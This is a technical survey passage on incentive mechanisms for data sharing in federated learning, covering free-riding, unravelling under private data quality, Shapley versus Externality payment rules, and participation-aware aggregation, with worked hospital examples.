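*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies agents who all draw data from the same distribution and want an accurate model. An agent's utility is its model's accuracy minus the cost of its records. In one example, accuracy with $m$ records is roughly $a(m)=0.95-2/\sqrt m$, or zero if this is negative.

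Suppose each record costs 0.001. A hospital working alone collects 100 records, because the next one would cost more than it adds in accuracy. If ten such hospitals share everything, they still collect only 100 records in total, because the 101st would cost the hospital collecting it more than that hospital would gain in accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when costs differ, only the agent with the lowest cost contributes, and it collects no more than it would alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding.

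Their remedy is accuracy shaping, which gives agents who contribute more a better model:

1. Up to 100 records, a hospital receives a model no better than its own records would produce.
2. For each further record, the server raises the accuracy by slightly more than the record costs.
3. This continues until the hospital receives the full model, trained on everyone's data.

The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on fewer records or adding noise. The table applies the formulas to the ten hospitals.

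| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Free sharing | 10 on average | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Contributions that maximise total utility | 46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping | 261 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Accuracy shaping collects as much data as possible without driving anyone away, so every agent gets exactly the utility it would have had alone, and the hospitals would be better off with free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because they expect that collecting the most data will benefit society most in the long term, through the people who use the models.

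Accuracy shaping can also make a project possible when records are expensive. If each record cost 0.05, no hospital would train alone, and free sharing would not change that. With accuracy shaping, ten hospitals could contribute about 16 records each and reach an accuracy of 0.79. But nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because the server then has no extra data to offer.

To apply the rule, the server needs to know how accuracy depends on the number of records. Hospitals need to know this too, and the rule leaves them no margin for error. A hospital that wrongly expects an accuracy of 0.76 from its own 100 records would leave. A hospital with unusual patients could wrongly stay. If the full model were 0.02 less accurate for those patients than the common curve predicts, the hospital would end up with 0.63 instead of 0.65. These examples are inferences from the formulas, because the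 proofs assume identical distributions and a known curve. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that agents with different data may behave quite differently.

### How private data quality drives good contributors away

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, model agents whose data differ in quality. All agents want a model for the same target distribution, but each can sample only from its own. An agent's quality gap $\theta_k$ is the largest difference, over all candidate models, between a model's expected loss on the agent's distribution and its expected loss on the target. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, agents compare upper bounds on their expected loss. Quality gaps add $2\theta_k$ to the bound for an agent training alone, and twice the average gap of the pooled data to the bound for an agent in the federation.

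If the server knows the gaps, the best plan is to let everyone join but take data only from the agents with the smallest gaps. The server asks each of these agents for as much data as the agent will give without leaving. An agent with good data could do well alone, so the server can't ask it for as much. A contributor therefore has a reason to claim its data are better than they are.

In a simplified example, three hospitals have gaps of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, but all claim a gap of 0. Each unit of loss lowers a hospital's utility by one unit. The server asks each hospital for the same amount of data, set so that a hospital with a gap of 0 would be indifferent between joining and training alone if all the claims were true. The table shows how much each hospital gains compared with training alone.

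| Members | Average gap | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.075 | left | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | left | left | 0 |

Hospital 1 has the best data, so it loses the most by pooling and leaves. This makes the pool worse, and hospital 2 leaves too. Economists call this unravelling. Capitaine and colleagues compare it to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't judge quality offer a price too low for the owners of good cars to accept.

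A proof shows that if the server relies on agents' claims about their data quality, every equilibrium without randomisation leaves the federation empty or containing only the agent with the worst data. An agent stays only if it overstates its quality by at least as much as the average agent in the federation does. All of them can meet this condition only if they overstate by the same amount. But each agent also wants to claim the best possible quality, so their overstatements would be equal only if their true quality were equal.

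VCG payments would solve the problem, but some agents would have to receive money, and Capitaine and colleagues look for a solution without payments. Their server tests the data instead of asking about them:

1. It takes a small number of records from every agent that joins.
2. It compares them with records from the target distribution to estimate the agent's gap.
3. It decides how much more data to request, treating the agent's data as slightly better than estimated so that it does not ask for too much.

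For yes-or-no predictions, the server can compare the agent's data with the target data by reversing the labels on the agent's records, mixing them with the target records, and training a model on both. If the model fits both well, the gap is large, because when the two sources agree, the reversed labels contradict the target labels and no model can fit both.

Everyone joining is then a Nash equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$. Capitaine and colleagues prove this without assuming that agents know their own quality, an assumption they consider unrealistic. The proof does require genuine records from each agent and from the target distribution.

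Agents who do not know their own quality may also be less likely to leave. If hospital 1 believed its data were only average, it would expect to lose nothing in the first row of the table and would stay at a cost of 0.10. This is an inference from the example, since Capitaine and colleagues prove unravelling only for agents who know their gaps.

A single target, like the reference distribution in Pang and colleagues' scheme, does not suit hospitals that want different models. For example, a children's hospital could appear to have poor data even if its records were ideal for its own purposes.

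### Relevance weights and two ways to pay

Alkarmi and colleagues let each agent value the others' data differently. The weight $w_{kj}$ measures how useful one of agent $j$'s records is to agent $k$, compared with one of agent $k$'s own. If agent $j$ contributes $s_j$, agent $k$'s payoff from the shared model is

$$a_k(s)=1-\xi_k^{-\beta},\qquad \xi_k=1+\sum_jw_{kj}s_j,$$

where $w_{kk}=1$, and a larger $\beta$ (up to 1) means that the payoff rises faster with data. The weights need not be symmetric. A hospital that adds noise to protect its patients may find other hospitals' records more useful than they find its own. Each record costs agent $k$ an amount $c_k$.

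They compare two payment rules that balance the budget. The Shapley rule comes from earlier work on fairness. An agent's Shapley value $\varphi_k$ is the average amount by which its data raise everybody's total payoff, across all the orders in which the agents could add their data. The server pays the agent $\varphi_k-a_k$, so the agent ends up with its Shapley value minus its costs.

The Externality rule adapts a classical mechanism for public goods. Each agent proposes a contribution for everyone and a price for each agent's data, and the rules ensure that no agent can influence the prices it faces itself. In equilibrium, contributions maximise total welfare, and agent $k$ receives

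$$c_ks_k-\beta\,\xi_k^{-\beta-1}(\xi_k-1).$$

The first part reimburses the agent's costs, as the pay-what-you-contribute rule does. The second charges the agent for all the relevant data in the model, including its own, at a price per unit equal to what one more unit would be worth to it.

#### An example with one atypical hospital

Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 have similar patients, so each values the other's data as much as its own. Hospital 3 has atypical patients, so it and the other two value each other's data a fifth as much as their own. Let $\beta=1$, measure data in batches of 100 records, and let each batch cost 0.03. The formulas from Alkarmi and colleagues then give these results.

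| Arrangement | Hospital | Batches contributed | Payoff | Payment received | Payoff plus payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Any | 4.77 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.684 |
| Externality | 1 and 2, each | 3.58 | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.789 |
| Externality | 3 | 3.89 | 0.842 | −0.016 | 0.709 |
| Shapley | 1 and 2, each | 7.40 | 0.943 | 0.015 | 0.735 |
| Shapley | 3 | 8.20 | 0.918 | −0.030 | 0.642 |

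The three hospitals contribute about twice as much data under the Shapley rule as under the Externality rule, and all three are worse off. Hospital 3 would be better off alone, although its data help the others.

#### Why the Shapley rule collects too much data

To maximise welfare, agents should contribute until another batch costs as much as it is worth to the whole group. The Shapley rule instead rewards a batch for its average value across all the orders in which agents could join. Batches are worth more in orders where the agent joins early, because there is little other data. For example, if hospital 3 joins first, its 8.2 batches raise the payoffs of hospitals 1 and 2 from zero to 0.62 each, even though those batches are only a fifth as relevant. In the actual federation, hospital 3's last batch costs 0.03 but is worth only about 0.008 to all three hospitals together.

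Alkarmi and colleagues prove that if no weight is negative, at least three agents benefit from each agent's data, and every agent contributes some but not all of its data, then no equilibrium of the Shapley rule maximises welfare and at least one agent contributes too much.

#### When agents are better off inside

If all weights are 1 and costs are equal, both rules leave every agent at least as well off as it would be alone. With these weights, each hospital in the example would end up with 0.81 under the Externality rule and 0.77 under the Shapley rule.

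The proof for the Shapley rule considers the orders in which agent $k$ comes first, which make up $1/K$ of all orders. In these orders, agent $k$'s data give each of the $K$ agents the payoff that agent $k$ could have reached alone. These orders are enough to make its Shapley value at least as large as its payoff from training alone. The argument fails when an agent's data are less useful to others, as with hospital 3. The server could keep hospital 3 by paying it about 0.041 in advance, but the money would have to come from outside the payment rule.

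The Externality rule also works for unequal weights, as long as none is negative. An agent's final utility under this rule depends only on $\xi_k$, the relevant data it has access to. With $\beta=1$, this utility is $(1-1/\xi_k)^2$, which rises with $\xi_k$. An agent working alone stops collecting data when its own benefit from another record no longer justifies the cost, whereas the welfare-maximising plan is also based on the benefit to others. Alkarmi and colleagues use this to prove that $\xi_k$ is never lower inside the federation than when the agent works alone. In the example, $\xi_k$ is 5.77 for a hospital working alone, while inside the federation it is 6.32 for hospital 3 and 8.94 for the other two.

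The proof requires every agent to contribute some but not all of its data, both when it acts alone and when it joins the federation. The mechanism also requires each agent's data to benefit at least three agents, including the contributor. A hospital whose data are so atypical that they help only one other hospital would not meet this second requirement.

#### Fairness against total welfare

Alkarmi and colleagues call a rule fully reciprocal if every agent's payoff plus payment is at least its Shapley value. The Shapley rule always meets this standard. The Externality rule meets it when all agents are alike and contribute equally, but often fails otherwise. In one of their examples with unequal positive weights, one agent received 80% of its Shapley value and another received 139%. In another example, with one slightly negative weight, the figures were 68% and 338%.

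The unfairness can also be small. In the three-hospital example, the Externality rule gives hospital 3 about 103% of its Shapley value and the other two about 99% of theirs. Hospital 3 would probably prefer this to a perfectly fair division that leaves it worse off than training alone.

#### Simulations

Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three identical agents. The Shapley rule led to larger contributions and lower welfare than the Externality rule at every cost and value of $\beta$ they tried, and the difference was greatest when payoffs rose quickly with data. When they varied the weights between two of the agents, the Shapley rule, unlike the Externality rule, sometimes left an agent worse off than training alone, even when every weight was positive.

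Another experiment used models trained on MNIST, with three agents who each had 400 images spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.001 per image, every agent gained from joining under both rules. At 0.01, some would have opted out under the Shapley rule. This is surprising because the theorem guarantees participation when agents have similar data, as these did. The result may differ because the theorem describes an equilibrium with a smooth payoff curve, while in the experiment the agents kept adjusting their contributions and their accuracy came from actual training.

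#### When data do harm

Data from a hospital with different clinical protocols can make the model worse for others, which corresponds to a negative weight. Alkarmi and colleagues measure an agent's net effect on the others by

$$T_k=\sum_{j\neq k}w_{jk}\,\xi_j^{-\beta-1},$$

which weights the usefulness of its data to each agent by how much that agent still gains from more data. Under the Externality rule, an agent is at least as well off inside if and only if $T_k$ is not negative, provided that others' data do not harm it on balance and the other conditions still hold. An agent that harms the group on balance therefore has a reason to leave.

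The Shapley rule also accounts for how the others' data affect an agent. In a simulation with four agents, the rule kept an agent whose data mildly harmed the others if their data harmed that agent too. If their data benefited the agent, joining was worthwhile only if the agent's data definitely benefited them. Alkarmi and colleagues have no general theorem for this case.

The payoff formula may understate the problem for atypical agents. If it gives other hospitals' data any positive weight, enough of that data brings a hospital's payoff arbitrarily close to 1. In the risk bounds for ordinary federated learning, however, data from patients unlike the hospital's own causes an error that collecting more of it does not remove.

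#### What if a hospital misjudges the weights?

Alkarmi and colleagues assume that agents know the weights, but a hospital that does not know its own data distribution can only estimate them. Although they do not analyse errors in these estimates, their formulas show what effects such errors could have.

Suppose hospital 3 believes the others' data are a fifth as relevant as its own (a weight of 0.2), and the Externality rule produces the contributions and payments in the table. If the true weight is 0.05, the hospital ends up with 0.676 instead of the 0.709 it expected. It would have been better off alone, as it would for any true weight below about 0.08.

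The participation theorem doesn't protect a hospital with mistaken beliefs, because it applies to the payoffs agents believe they have. If those beliefs meet the theorem's conditions, the hospital always expects to gain from joining, so this kind of error leads it to stay when it should leave, not the reverse. It could discover the mistake by testing the model on fresh records.

### Adjusting contributions round by round

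An agent can also learn during training how much data to contribute. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) proposes IncentFedAvg, an algorithm without payments. In each round, the server tells every agent how much data the others are using, and each agent trains on a random subset of its own data. As in UPBReD, the agent then raises its amount if another record would be worth more to it than the record costs, and lowers it otherwise. The server uses the new amounts as weights when it averages the models.

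The game between agents has exactly one equilibrium if it is strongly monotone, which roughly means that an agent's incentive to add data weakens fast enough as contributions grow. Maleki and colleagues prove that, in this case, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. They also bound the error of the shared model. When there may be several equilibria, they add a small adjustment that fades over time and steers the agents towards the one with the highest welfare.

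In the main experiments, agents value records by label. If $q_k$ lists the share of each label in agent $k$'s data, a record from agent $j$ is worth $q_k\cdot q_j$ to agent $k$, which is the sum of the products of matching shares. An agent that sees only one digit values each of its own records at 1, while an agent that sees all ten equally often values each of its own at 0.1.

In an MNIST experiment with five agents, three rose to their maximum contributions, for a total of 46,000 images, and two fell to zero. Maleki and colleagues present this outcome as the best of several equilibria. But under their formula, the value of an agent's next record does not depend on what the others contribute. Each agent therefore wants to contribute either everything or nothing, and there is only one equilibrium unless a record's value exactly equals its cost. The experiment shows that the algorithm finds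 this equilibrium but does not test which one it would reach if there were several.

The algorithm does not compare an agent's result with what the agent could achieve alone, and it sends the model even to agents who contribute nothing. It therefore accounts for how much agents contribute, but not for whether they would join.

To follow it, an agent needs to know only how its payoff and costs change with one more record, not its whole payoff curve. Even this can be hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose an agent's data contain all ten digits equally often. If the agent estimates its label shares from 20 images, it will, on average, value one of its own records at 0.145 instead of the true 0.1. If a record costs 0.12, the agent may contribute everything and lose 0.02 on each record.

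In a strongly monotone game, if agents' estimates of these slopes are off by at most $e$ overall, the equilibrium moves by at most $e/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly monotone the game is. This bound follows from the definition of strong monotonicity, but it can be large. With $\mu=0.00001$, the strength of the extra term that Maleki and colleagues use to make their first experiments strongly monotone, an error of 0.01 could shift contributions by up to 1,000 records. They do not study estimation errors.

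### Choosing weights so that agents stay

In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents test the shared model instead of predicting its value. In each round, an agent compares the shared model with its own on held-out records and takes part only if the shared model is better.

This check can make ordinary federated learning fail. The first shared model averages very different local models, so it often performs badly for everyone. Agents reject it, the server receives fewer updates, and the next model is no better. In experiments with 10 or 20 agents on two photo datasets, participation under FedAvg fell below 12%.

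Their method, FedUCA, has the server adjust each agent's weight to keep it in:

1. The server tells each agent the weight $\alpha_k$ that its model had in the shared model.
2. The agent uses this weight to subtract its own model from the average, which leaves the combined model of everyone else.
3. It mixes this model with its newly trained one in different proportions and measures the accuracy of each mixture on its held-out records.
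4. It fits a curve to the results and sends the server the three numbers that describe the curve, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept.
5. The server chooses weights that bring as many agents as possible up to their thresholds, or close to them.

An agent's accuracy is usually highest at an intermediate weight, because it benefits from both its own data and everyone else's. On the more uneven of two CIFAR-10 data splits, FedUCA kept 53% of agents participating and reached 66.9% accuracy, while FedAvg kept 11% and reached 16.6%. Forcing all agents to take part for the first five rounds raised FedAvg's accuracy to 47.7%, so a bad start explains much, but not all, of the difference.

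The server calculates several sets of weights and gives each agent its average weight across them. If the fitted curves are concave, an agent's accuracy at its average weight is at least as high as its average accuracy across the sets. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that this difference can satisfy agents when no single set of weights could, but the average is itself a single set that the server could have chosen directly. The extra sets may still help by providing a safety margin. With five sets instead of one, participation on CIFAR-10 rose from 29% to 53%.

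#### Errors in the agents' tests

To use FedUCA, an agent needs only held-out records and the weight $\alpha_k$. The agent's estimates can still be wrong, partly because the fitted curve combines its newly trained model with older models from the others, which makes the curve slightly too optimistic. Yashwanth and colleagues measured this effect. When agents instead checked the actual shared model, participation on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% to 40%, and accuracy fell from about 66% to 58%. Some agents had apparently stayed because of the optimistic estimate. Allowing a shortfall of 3% in this check restored the original figures, so the agents who stayed by mistake lost little and helped the shared model.

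Errors that raise an agent's threshold do more damage. When all agents raised their thresholds by 5%, participation fell from 53% to 40% and accuracy fell by three percentage points. With a 10% increase, participation fell to 1.3% and the model did no better than guessing. Yashwanth and colleagues intended this as a test of strategic exaggeration, but an honest agent that overestimates its own model would send the same inflated threshold. For a hospital whose model is right 60% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 100 held-out patients has a standard error of about five percentage points. Honest errors would raise some thresholds and lower others, so they should do less harm than the coordinated increase in the experiment.

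FedUCA assumes that agents report their curves and thresholds truthfully. The experiment shows that exaggerating is self-defeating when every agent does it, but not what happens when only one does. That agent might receive a weight that suits it better, leaving agents who reported honestly worse off.
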